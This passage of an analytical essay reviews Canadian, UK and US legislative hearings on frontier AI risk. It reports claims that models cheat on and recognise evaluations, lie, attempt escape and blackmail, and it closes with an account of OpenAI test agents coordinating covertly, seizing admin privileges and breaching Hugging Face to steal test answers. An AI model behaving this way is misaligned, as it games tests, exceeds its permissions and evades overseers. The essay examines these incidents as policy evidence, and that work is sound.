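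The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI) agreed to the study, proposed by Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois, on September 17, 2025. On November 26, Thériault told colleagues that a public "Statement on Superintelligence" had astonished him (ETHI, *Evidence*, 2025). But he then paraphrased a different statement, signed by Altman and Amodei in 2023, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the 2023 statement, the "Statement on Superintelligence", from the Future of Life Institute, asks for a ban.

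Canada had no general AI law for the committee to examine. The government had introduced one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in 2022 as part of a larger bill that also covered privacy. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, before the Commons industry committee had finished with it. Antoine Guilmain, a data protection lawyer, told ETHI that the Act's last version referred to future regulations at least 70 times in 20 pages, which left officials to define much of its meaning later. He also thought that few organizations could carry out all the assessments the Act required. Without the Act, Canada relied on existing laws and a voluntary code for companies using generative AI.

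### Seven witnesses with one warning

| Witness | Affiliation | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antoine Guilmain | Gowling WLG, a law firm | Nov. 26, 2025 | Adapt existing laws before writing new ones |
| Malo Bourgon | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Nov. 26, 2025 | Stop the race to superintelligence by international agreement |
| Connor Leahy | Conjecture, an AI safety company | Dec. 1, 2025 | Ban superintelligence at home and by treaty |
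| Gabriel Alfour | Conjecture | Dec. 1, 2025 | Ban it, and regulate the abilities that lead to it |
| Wyatt Tessari L'Allié | AI Governance and Safety Canada | Jan. 26, 2026 | Lead global talks and prepare for a crisis |
| David Krueger | Université de Montréal | Feb. 2, 2026 | Stop making advanced AI chips |
| Anthony Aguirre | Future of Life Institute | Feb. 2, 2026 | Ban superintelligence until it is shown to be safe |
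| Max Tegmark | MIT and Future of Life Institute | Feb. 2, 2026 | Approve AI products as regulators approve medicines |
| Philippe Dufresne | Privacy Commissioner | Feb. 2, 2026 | Give privacy regulators the power to issue orders |
| Evan Solomon | Minister of AI | Feb. 5, 2026 | Avoid being "cheerleaders or doomsayers" |
| Mark Schaan | Department of Industry | Feb. 5, 2026 | Fund safety research, standards and sector rules |

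The seven witnesses who warned of extinction came from five organizations and appeared on four panels. The only other witness on those panels was Guilmain, a lawyer, so members who wanted a second opinion on what a model could do had to ask Guilmain or wait for another session. No company that builds frontier models appeared on those panels, and neither did the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in 2024 to study the risks of advanced systems. Bourgon himself suggested that the House ask the heads of the leading companies to testify under oath.

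ETHI heard from optimists at other times. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, said on December 1 that witnesses' opinions had ranged widely and that some had been very positive about AI's benefits. But evidence of benefits does not rebut an argument about loss of control, because a technology can be excellent for medicine and still become uncontrollable. An AI researcher who had examined that argument and rejected it would have been a more useful witness.

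By February 2, Thériault thought that scientific consensus was "becoming clearer with each committee sitting", according to the committee's *Evidence* (2026). The choice of witnesses made that almost inevitable. The *International AI Safety Report*, published that month, found experts deeply split on loss of control. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, said the committee had heard from only one woman and asked whether women in the field saw the dangers differently. Krueger named three women who shared his concerns, but nobody asked him which researchers disagreed.

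### A capability: new viruses

On January 26, Tessari L'Allié told the committee that AI could already help to create new viruses that "the human body would have a hard time fighting". He cited no model, experiment or virus, according to the committee's *Evidence* (2026). Moments earlier, he had described himself as "more of a generalist" and referred members to the experts inside AI laboratories. Thériault, whose questions had prompted the remark, then asked about the superpowers and whether Tessari L'Allié was optimistic.

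The claim needed at least two more questions: had anyone made such a virus, and could it infect people? Using a model to suggest a genetic sequence is a much smaller step than growing a working virus from it in a laboratory. The claim also went further than developers had in 2025, when they said only that they could not rule out their models helping novices build a biological weapon. Even Amodei's 2023 forecast was based on six months of work with specialists.

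Alfour had made a broader claim on December 1, that current systems were already good at hacking and persuasion. He said in the committee's *Evidence* (2025) that several AI safety institutes had obtained such results, but he did not name the institutes or models. Lapointe then asked him what he would measure. Alfour said that besides hacking and persuasion, he would track how few people a company needs to develop its next AI system. A number near zero would mean that AI was improving itself, so researchers could use it as a warning indicator. Lapointe did not ask what the current number was, and turned to international cooperation.

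### A behaviour: models that notice tests

Bourgon testified that developers were catching frontier models cheating on evaluations. He said the models' written reasoning showed growing signs of attempted deception, and that models increasingly recognized when someone was testing them. He argued that this recognition threatens the validity of all future safety evaluations.

Bourgon named no study or model and gave no rate, but two months later Bengio and colleagues confirmed both the cheating and the recognition of tests. He called the behaviour of current systems concerning but not catastrophic.

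The first members to question him asked about regulation instead. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked whether voluntary codes were enough or whether the danger called for a moratorium. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, asked both witnesses whether governments should regulate how companies develop AI or only how people use it. Sari was right to raise this choice, which had divided the European Parliament from several national governments. Bourgon's evidence was relevant because a model that conceals what it can do is a problem before anyone uses it. But Guilmain answered by describing the three levels of AI and warning that superintelligence would not happen overnight.

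Tegmark gave a more dramatic example on February 2, saying that more than a million AI agents on a new site called Moltbook were writing to each other about how they should perhaps get rid of humans. Nobody asked how many of the messages came from agents whose owners had told them what to write, or how many mentioned humans at all. People can easily get a language model to produce threatening text, so the number of agents on the site is weak evidence of what they are inclined to do.

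### A timeline: one to five years

Four witnesses gave dates.

| Witness | What would arrive | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | Superintelligence | By 2030 or sooner | Estimates by unnamed "leading scientists" |
| Tessari L'Allié | Smarter-than-human AI, as a possibility | 2028–31 | Company chiefs, experts and whistle-blowers |
| Krueger | Superintelligence | About 2031 | His own judgement, which he said many shared |
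| Aguirre | AI able to do any human cognitive task | 2027–31 | Continuation of recent progress |

These four forecasts overlap as evidence. Tessari L'Allié relied partly on company chiefs, who Krueger told the committee may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Only Aguirre gave a method that members could have examined. He argued that AI would reach human level within five years if progress continued at the same pace. Members could have asked which measure of progress he meant and where human ability falls on it. Bengio and colleagues had also made clear that progress at the same pace was not guaranteed.

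Barrett came closest to testing the forecasts. On January 26 he asked Tessari L'Allié which "evidence-based risks" justified urgent federal action, and how the committee could avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié listed suicides encouraged by chatbots, lost jobs for young people, scams and cyberattacks. He conceded that these did not in themselves justify a response across the whole government, and said they mattered because of "where they're headed". His main recommendation therefore depended on the two-to-five-year forecast, just as Altman's case for licensing had depended on a forecast in 2023. Barrett did not ask what supported the forecast. He turned to deepfakes, and said at the end of his time that Parliament might first have to deal with the harms already happening.

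Guilmain, a data protection lawyer, took the opposing view, pointing out that people had been talking about artificial superintelligence since the 1950s, through advances and setbacks. This is a fair reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't address the evidence of the past few years, which someone in his field could not be expected to assess. It is too early to judge any of the four forecasts. Even Aguirre's earliest date is February 2027, and he said only that AI "could well" be that capable within the period.

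On February 2, Hardy pressed a technical witness, Krueger, for evidence. Krueger had said that companies were building AI to replace workers, and Hardy asked whether companies that had already replaced people were getting a return on their spending. When Krueger talked about the next few years, Hardy asked again about the present. Krueger admitted that he didn't know what companies were looking at. He argued that the prospect of superintelligence, not current returns, was driving the investment, but nobody pressed for evidence about superintelligence in the same way.

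### Solomon's hour

ETHI invited the minister, Evan Solomon, 11 times before he came, according to its chair, the Conservative John Brassard. The committee had asked for two hours, and Solomon stayed for one.

Members questioned Solomon most effectively about public spending. Barrett said that the tax agency had spent $18 million on a chatbot that gave wrong information 66% of the time, and repeatedly asked Solomon whether that was acceptable. Michael Cooper, another Conservative, pressed him on $240 million that the government had given the Canadian company Cohere for a data centre, which an American company was to build and run. Solomon answered neither question directly, but readers of the committee's *Evidence* (2026) can see what he avoided because the members cited figures. They had no comparable figures on how AI models behave.

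Thériault asked what the minister, Solomon, would do about superintelligence. Solomon replied that there was "not necessarily a lot of consensus". He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of Canada's best-known AI scientists, were worried, while a third, Rich Sutton, had "a slightly different view". He pointed to the AI Safety Institute and to planned laws on privacy and data. A privacy law can limit the data used to train a model, but it does not give anyone a way to stop a model that has escaped control.

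Thériault replied that experts did agree there was a risk, and disagreed only on "whether we are playing Russian roulette with one, two, or three bullets". With a six-shot revolver, the chance of death would be about 17%, 33% or 50%. Three days earlier, Aguirre had told the committee that many people building these systems put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, or roughly one bullet, and that some experts outside the companies went higher. Thériault had presented a disputed range as the minimum that everybody accepted. Solomon was right about the lack of consensus, but he used it as a reason to say little. A government that thinks the chance of a disaster could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20% still has to decide what to do about the upper end.

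Thériault said that AI had carried out a large cyberattack the previous autumn with little human help, and asked how Canada was preparing for more. Solomon cited Bill C-8, a cybersecurity bill then before Parliament, and the government's investment in quantum technology. His point about quantum technology dealt with a different danger, since quantum computers threaten encryption, while an AI agent can break in through an ordinary software flaw.

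Finally, Thériault asked whether Solomon would recommend a pause and work with other countries on a structure to prevent a race to superintelligence. With time running out, Brassard wanted a nearly one-word answer. Solomon did not say yes or no, but said that the government had put $50 million into the safety institute and that safety was "top of mind".

Mark Schaan, a senior official, stayed after the minister left, but members spent much of the second hour arguing over a motion about access to government records, leaving about 20 minutes for questions. Thériault asked him about a proposal from an earlier witness, Miotti, that Canada ban superintelligence on its soil and lay the groundwork for a treaty. Schaan listed an international network of safety institutes, an agreement with Germany that covers safety research, and support for LawZero, a research organization that Bengio founded. Canada's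 main role in the network is research on synthetic content, which concerns deepfakes more than loss of control. Schaan took no position on a ban or a treaty.

Solomon, the minister responsible for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, was present, but no member asked him or Schaan what the institute had found. Schaan said its purpose included working out how to test advanced systems for potential harm, so it was the obvious place to check Bourgon's claims about cheating and Alfour's about hacking.

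### What ETHI could recommend

ETHI does not appear to have published a report on the study by early December 2026, ten months after Solomon testified. There are therefore no committee recommendations to compare with the evidence, but the transcripts show how well the evidence supports the remedies witnesses proposed.

Leahy's model for a treaty was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it, which shows that rivals can cooperate. But those governments were responding to measured damage, since scientists had found the hole in the ozone layer in 1985. The ETHI witnesses had no comparable measurement to cite, because nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists. This is partly why Leahy and Alfour also wanted limits on its precursors, such as AI systems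 that improve themselves. Alfour acknowledged that deciding which abilities to regulate would be "a moving target".

Krueger and Aguirre were more concrete about enforcement. When Thériault asked whether anyone could verify an agreement, both pointed to computer chips. A handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips, and Aguirre said essentially one company makes them, on machines from one supplier. He wanted hardware controls that would reveal what the chips were doing and could shut them down. Krueger preferred to stop making the chips and close the factories, because he doubted there was time for a more complicated scheme.

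The committee heard the proposal to "stop building the chips", but no member asked how long such controls would work, and nobody raised the problem of improving algorithms. If algorithms become six times more efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 46 in three years. A freeze on new chips would not affect those already in data centres, which is presumably why Krueger also suggested getting rid of them. He could reply that researchers need chips to discover better algorithms, so a shortage would slow that progress too, and that his aim was to gain some time.

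Tegmark argued that AI should be regulated like medicine, with companies required to show government-appointed experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. He cited thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, which he said had caused more than 100,000 babies in North America to be born without arms or legs and had led to the creation of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both claims were wrong, and no member corrected him. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected babies worldwide, and the FDA, which dates from 1906, had refused to approve the drug. The true history supports his argument better, because a regulator that could withhold approval spared American families most of the harm.

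Krueger's testimony posed a bigger difficulty for Tegmark's scheme. Krueger, who appeared beside him, had told members that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe, and that money would not change this in the foreseeable future. Tegmark himself said that nobody knew how to guarantee that a model would not help terrorists or overthrow a government. His scheme might work well for harms such as suicidal thoughts among teenagers who use a chatbot, because a trial could count them. Applied to loss of control, it would keep the most capable models off the market indefinitely, even though he insisted that he was not asking for a pause.

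Leslie Church, a Liberal, asked Aguirre whether any organization was drafting a model code that legislatures could adopt. He named none. He said that nobody builds the capacity to evaluate and certify AI systems until a law requires it, but legislators hesitate to pass such a law before that capacity exists. He suggested starting small, for instance with child safety tests.

The remedy with the best evidence was giving the Privacy Commissioner the power to issue orders to companies, which he lacks. The commissioner, Dufresne, had investigated a data breach at 23andMe, a genetic testing company, jointly with his British counterpart, and they reached the same findings. Britain fined the company, while Canada could only make recommendations. Dufresne had also told the owner of Pornhub to obtain direct consent from everyone in its videos. The company refused, so he had to take it to court, and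 the practice continued in the meantime. Dufresne had an obvious interest in gaining more power, but the 23andMe case is unusually good evidence because the two regulators had the same facts and different powers. The same limit applied to his investigations of OpenAI and the Grok chatbot, which were under way at the time. If ETHI does report, its members can support a recommendation for order-making powers with evidence much more easily than one about chips.

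### The other Canadian studies

The other committees' timetables overlapped with ETHI's and with each other's. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2026) shows that its AI study was two meetings over its planned number in mid-February. The industry committee began its own AI study on March 9 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). Giuliani, writing for the campaign group Mines Action Canada, reports that the industry committee held its last meeting on the study on June 16, after covering military AI, autonomous weapons and public trust, and that its report was due in the autumn. In the Senate, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology has until December 31, 2026, to report on AI's effects, including "ethics, privacy and safety", which nearly describes ETHI's subject. The Senate's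 transport and communications committee also took up AI.

These committees do not appear to have pooled their evidence, and they may have repeated each other's work. Solomon told ETHI that he had appeared before the science committee earlier the same week. The science committee's *Evidence* (2026) dates its meeting on his mandate to February 2, the day ETHI heard Krueger, Aguirre and Tegmark. The minister therefore appeared before both committees within four days, and ETHI got only half the time it wanted with him.

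Deepfakes came up repeatedly. In February 2026, Solomon described to ETHI a bill that would make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes. In April, the heritage committee called for standardized labels on AI-generated content, according to CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026). In November, The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the Commons status of women committee had heard dozens of witnesses on AI over four weeks, and that some wanted the government to criminalize creating sexual deepfakes. This was a useful refinement, since a ban on sharing does not apply to the maker until the image is shared, and ETHI could have considered it in February.

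Sharing evidence on jobs might have changed what members believed. Aguirre told ETHI that AI companies aimed to replace "tens of per cent of the labour force". The Senate human rights committee studied AI from February to May 2026, and its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, found the net effect on employment inconclusive but warned of fewer entry-level jobs for young people. The two accounts are compatible because Aguirre was forecasting and the senators were describing the present, but a member who knew only one of them would have missed either the forecast or the current evidence.

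The government developed its plans separately. Solomon told ETHI in February that a national AI strategy was coming "very soon". In late May, Prime Minister Mark Carney was still promising it for the following week, according to paNOW's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* (2026). By then public debate had shifted toward safety and social effects. On September 29, Carney said that Parliament would take up AI safety in its autumn session. Le Journal de Joliette's *Le Parlement va se pencher sur la sécurité de l'IA, dit Carney* links this to news reports suggesting that OpenAI's chatbot had guided the person responsible for a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Carney was responding to harm that people associated with an existing product, the kind Barrett had wanted to deal with first. It was unclear whether he meant a new law or a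 digital safety bill already before Parliament.

On December 1, 2026, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026) reported that MPs from several parties, "engulfed by studies" of AI, were interested in a permanent House committee on the technology. A single committee could stop members from asking the same minister the same questions. It would also leave the House with one witness list on AI, so the choice of witnesses would matter even more than it did at ETHI.

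## The UK human rights and Treasury committees, 2025–26

Two British committees took up frontier AI through their work on other subjects, as Canada's ethics committee had. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, with six members from each House of Parliament, opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law protected people's rights against AI. The inquiry dealt mainly with privacy, discrimination and redress, but the committee also heard a computer scientist argue that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The Treasury Committee, which scrutinizes the finance ministry and the financial regulators, had a narrower focus. In June 2026 it wrote to three public bodies about frontier models, and the Bank of England's reply deals with the danger of cyberattacks on banks.

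### Yampolskiy's argument

Alton (2025), in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*, described Stephen Hawking's and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings of existential threats as context for the inquiry, which he then chaired. On December 17, 2025, his committee discussed these threats with two professors at American universities: Roman Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI's effects on work and education at the Wharton School.

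Yampolskiy made his case in short answers to different members. Put in order, the argument in the uncorrected transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), runs like this:

1. No AI company has published a paper, a patent or even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control superintelligence at any level of capability.
2. Existing systems have lied, tried to escape and resorted to blackmail in tests, and companies release them anyway.
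3. AI will match people at any work done on a computer between 2027 and 2030, and will probably then improve itself until it is superintelligent.
4. People could not anticipate what such a system would do, because the gap in intelligence would be like the one between squirrels and humans.
5. Governments should therefore ban it, and allow research to restart only if someone finds a way to control it indefinitely.

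Yampolskiy has argued for years that people cannot control superintelligence, but his evidence to the committee supports a weaker claim, that nobody has shown how to. The lack of a method counts more heavily against control being possible if someone was likely to have found one by now. Consider a member who initially gives control a 50% chance of being possible. If it is possible, and a workable method had a 20% chance of appearing by 2025, the lack of one lowers the member's estimate to 44%. If the method had a 90% chance of appearing, the estimate falls to 9%. A member could have asked how many people had looked for a method, and for how long.

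Yampolskiy did not offer the committee a proof of impossibility, which would have been much stronger evidence. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. This theorem does not show that every superintelligent system would be uncontrollable, because engineers can verify particular programs they have designed to be easy to check.

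Yampolskiy's proposed ban rests on the view that developers should have to show that a system is controllable before they build it, which is easier to defend when a mistake could kill everyone. The ban doesn't require control to be impossible, and he would lift it if someone found a method. It is harder to establish that a ban would work. Yampolskiy proposed distinguishing dangerous research from safe research by the diversity of the training data, since a system for biology can learn from DNA alone while general superintelligence needs "basically, all the available data". Ordinary chatbots also learn from very diverse data, so this test would catch them too. He admitted that his measures would at best delay the problem.

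### What the members asked

| Member | Questions |
|---|---|
| Lord Alton | How have your views on AI developed? Has anyone made a good start on regulating it? |
| Baroness Lawrence | Can big technology companies regulate themselves? How should the government regulate them? |
| Lord Murray | What will AI change in ten years, and how certain are you? Is it useful to focus on unknown risks? How do you stop superintelligence? |
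| Sir Desmond Swayne | How worried are you, from one to ten? How can we prepare? |
| Juliet Campbell | Will the risks outweigh the benefits? |
| Lord Dholakia | Which two things should we recommend? |

None of the six members present questioned the inference from "nobody has shown how to control it" to "nobody can". When Yampolskiy said that companies had no way of controlling what they were building, Lawrence replied, "That is scary stuff", and Alton asked for good examples of regulation. Nobody asked which systems had resorted to blackmail, or under what instructions. Three months earlier, legislative staff in California had softened their account of the best-known blackmail case.

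Murray asked the best question, because he wanted a degree of certainty as well as a forecast. Yampolskiy answered that there was "probably a 90% chance of that happening within that timeframe". He had just discussed human-level AI, superintelligence and mass unemployment, and he then said that companies might be slow to use what AI could do. The 90% could therefore refer to any of several events, and Murray did not ask which.

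Yampolskiy had taken his dates from prediction markets, which he called the best tool for predicting the future. Mollick told the committee that in 2022 the best forecasters put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and insiders put it at 8%. Two companies' systems did so in 2025. This is a reason to be cautious about anyone's dates, but the forecasters erred by expecting progress to be too slow, so it doesn't suggest that Yampolskiy's dates are too early.

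Swayne had received a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's book against superintelligence, and had read the introduction. He linked the subject to the committee's remit through the right to life. Yampolskiy rated his concern at eleven out of ten, and Mollick rated his at four or five. Mollick was more sceptical that superintelligence would arrive, but said he had no way of measuring the risk. The committee therefore heard a second opinion on AI at work and in schools, but not on whether anyone could control a superintelligent system.

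### Control in the later sessions

The transcript of the next session, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), lists Iulian Serban as a witness. He is a research director at LawZero, Bengio's organization, which is trying to design AI that stays safe as it becomes more capable. LawZero therefore works on the assumption that Yampolskiy's problem may have a solution. That made Serban a much better person to ask about control than the company witnesses. According to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, Google sent its head of human rights, Meta a privacy executive, and Microsoft a manager responsible for technology and society. The list of the 2026 sessions does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

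*Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) records three regulators' testimony to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on February 4, 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which can do great good and great damage, and asked whether any of the regulators had the power to approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the Equality and Human Rights Commission answered, "We do not." William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said that organizations had to consult his office about high-risk uses of personal data but that it had no veto. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said it had no powers over the "upstream layer" where companies develop models.

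Nobody raised superintelligence or loss of control that day. But the answers matter for Yampolskiy's ban, because a government whose regulators cannot keep a chatbot off the market would need a new power to stop a company from building something far more capable. Funding would also be a problem. Stephenson said her commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, came closest to rejecting Yampolskiy's concern. On February 25 he told the committee that AI was a significant advance but, at heart, "an algorithmic method that is not novel". He had just returned from a summit in India and said the discussion there had made "a very helpful shift" from "abstract, very long-term questions" to people's daily experience. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, attending as a guest, replied that AI's impacts were new even if the technology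 was not. Her objection is right, because a familiar method can still produce a system that people cannot control.

Onwurah also asked about tests in which AISI researchers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan would not claim to be "deeply confident" that Britain could meet the challenge. But he saw no reason to redesign the AISI to improve its access to models, an assurance that Anthropic's refusal in September made look premature. No member put Yampolskiy's argument or his proposed ban to the minister.

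On September 7, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly gone beyond their instructions, Narayan told the Commons that "our ability to understand, secure, and control these systems must advance". He now treated control as a current problem, though he had not adopted Yampolskiy's view.

### The report of September 2026

A week later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill, a new regulator, and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), the committee made 20 recommendations, including duties on developers to look for possible harm and a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions. The government had until November 14 to respond.

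The committee's summary covers discrimination, privacy and redress, but not superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. The ban it describes applies to uses of AI, whereas Yampolskiy wanted to ban a kind of system. The case for a new regulator is easy to trace to the hearings, where Chakrabarti established that none of the three existing bodies could block a product. Yampolskiy's evidence had no comparable effect on the main proposals.

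Leaving his ban out of those proposals was better than endorsing it on the basis of one session of untested evidence. But Swayne had shown that the subject fell within the committee's remit, and the summary, which lists the main threats to human rights, could have explained why it left out the largest one anyone had described. The committee also wrote that its evidence remained relevant, although it had heard its last witness in February. This was reasonable for the evidence on discrimination by facial recognition systems, but much less so for the evidence on the control of AI agents. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) quotes Alex Sobel, who had succeeded Alton as chair and had not attended the December session, as saying that Britain was unprepared for AI's consequences, "however potentially dire they may be".

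### Why the Treasury Committee wrote to the Bank

The Treasury Committee had already spent a year on AI in finance. In January 2026 it accused the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public to serious harm (SCL, *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms*, 2026). Its chair, Meg Hillier, wrote that she did not feel confident the financial system was ready for a major AI incident (City AM, *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks*). On April 1 the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden, rejected the "wait and see" charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

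Within two weeks, Anthropic launched its Mythos model. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said the company might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Insurance Journal, 2026). In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury jointly warned that frontier models already exceeded the abilities of a skilled human hacker, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). At the end of that month, Reuters reported in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* that British banks still could not use Mythos to check their own defences.

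On June 25 Hillier wrote to the Bank, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations defend themselves against hackers. Bailey's reply shows that she asked him who was leading on financial services and whether the Bank had received government support.

### What Bailey conceded and avoided

Bailey replied in two weeks with *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), agreeing that frontier AI posed "a significant risk". He wrote that in tests models had planned and carried out cyberattacks on their own, that the safeguards against misuse were not always reliable, and that experts expected such abilities to spread to models anyone can download and modify. He also said the Bank was considering whether its standard for how well firms must recover from an attack was still high enough.

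Bailey warned that a flood of software flaws found by AI could itself disrupt the financial system, because firms would have to change their software faster and would make more mistakes. By May 22, Anthropic said that Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. At an hour per flaw, checking them all would take one person almost 13 working years.

The letter is more careful than the May joint statement. Bailey explained that success in a simulation does not show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended target, and that the best models still struggled to work covertly in realistic conditions. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed later that month, weakened his reassurance because the target was a real company. It did not show that a bank would be as easy to breach.

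Bailey was less direct about who was in charge. He called cyber resilience "inherently a shared responsibility" and described meetings, guidance and working groups. According to a footnote, the Treasury is the lead department for the sector's resilience, which partly answers the question but leaves open who would take decisions if several banks failed at once. He praised the government support from the NCSC and the AISI but did not say whether it was enough.

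Bailey also said that he could not publish information about individual firms' readiness, so he would describe it "at an aggregate level". But he gave no aggregate figures, such as the share of large banks that had tested their recovery plans against an AI-driven attack. He also did not say how likely the Bank considered any of the three scenarios it had used to study the danger. He wrote that only trusted partners had access to the most powerful models and that some restriction on access was an important way to manage the risks. He did not say whether British banks were among those partners, a question he had answered in a television interview in May.

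The other exchanges took longer to become public or produced less. The NCSC replied on July 16, but the Treasury Committee did not publish the reply, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026), until September 2. That day, A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reported that the FCA had reviewed how firms were preparing for frontier models and had introduced no new rules or guidance.

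### Letters and hearings

When a committee writes to an accountable body, officials have time to check facts and state their limits, and members can hold them to the written reply. Hillier, for example, can ask Bailey in a year whether the Bank raised its recovery standard. But the person replying decides how much of each question to answer. In September, a different committee chair asked Narayan about AI regulation. The minister confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about it the week before, and he enclosed an article he had published in The Times.

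Witnesses find it harder to evade questions in a hearing than in a letter. Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had completed the review of gaps in AI regulation that MPs had requested in 2023. He talked about online safety. When she followed up, he admitted that he had "not seen a single look" at the gaps across AI. She told him he had found one gap and kept asking until he agreed that he was confident only about his own department. A written reply would probably have covered only online safety. Bailey had offered to say more at a hearing, where Hillier could have pressed him in the same way on who would give the orders during an attack. Hearing firms' confidential results would have required a private session.

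Time and expertise also limit hearings. Narayan repeatedly offered to write to the committee about matters outside his department, and when a vote in the Lords ended the session with two questions unasked, Alton added them to the list for the minister's letter. Yampolskiy's claim was also well suited to written follow-up, because members who could not judge it on the spot could have asked him for his best evidence that control is impossible and sent it to a critic. At the December session, Alton did ask Mollick to send examples of AI tutoring in writing.

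## The US Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, September 2026

When US senators questioned Altman and Amodei in 2023, they discussed future dangers. By September 2026, they had an incident to examine. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, and outside researchers had reconstructed much of what the agents did. On September 30, a subcommittee led by Josh Hawley heard five witnesses on the breach and what might follow it. The witnesses had fairly solid evidence about the breach but much less for their forecasts.

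### The breach

OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well models can hack. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the agents then began communicating with one another, and some gained administrative privileges on company systems. On July 4 one of their changes caused an outage, which alerted OpenAI. The company revoked the privileges, patched the system and continued training the models. Within days the agents had set up a new message board. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

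Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers between July 9 and July 13, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said that the models had been running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible. The breach is therefore weak evidence about the products the public uses, but much better evidence about risks inside a laboratory, where developers run their newest models before anyone else has seen them.

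On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page report on how its agents had hacked Hugging Face (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published 91 pages of their own the same day. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their inquiry covered June 26 to July 13 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI could redact the text, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had let the researchers in voluntarily and had no legal duty to publish so much detail.

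### What OpenAI knew

Hawley opened an investigation in early September, first reported in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) quoted allegations from his letter to Altman. Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards. He also wrote that between July 4 and July 7 its leaders had a compromised server rebuilt and approved a restart "without understanding what the agents were doing". The attack on Hugging Face began two days later.

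According to the Center for AI Safety, the agents formed their swarm without OpenAI's knowledge. Both versions may be right, if the company noticed a message board in May but missed how it grew. The difference matters because restarting a test would be a mistake after one surprise but might be reckless after two months of warnings. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question because their inquiry started on June 26, and only OpenAI's records and staff could settle it.

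Altman declined to testify. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held "dozens of meetings" with members of Congress in recent weeks (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Senators therefore had OpenAI's account from a published report and private conversations, neither of which let them ask in public who had approved the restart and what that person knew.

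TechSpot reported that Hawley's written questions covered earlier containment failures, the websites that agents had used to coordinate, the limits on outside investigators, and whether changes to Astra, an OpenAI model, made its behavior harder to monitor. Other senators sent separate questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). No answers from OpenAI were public by the day of the hearing, so the witnesses could not comment on them.

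### Five witnesses

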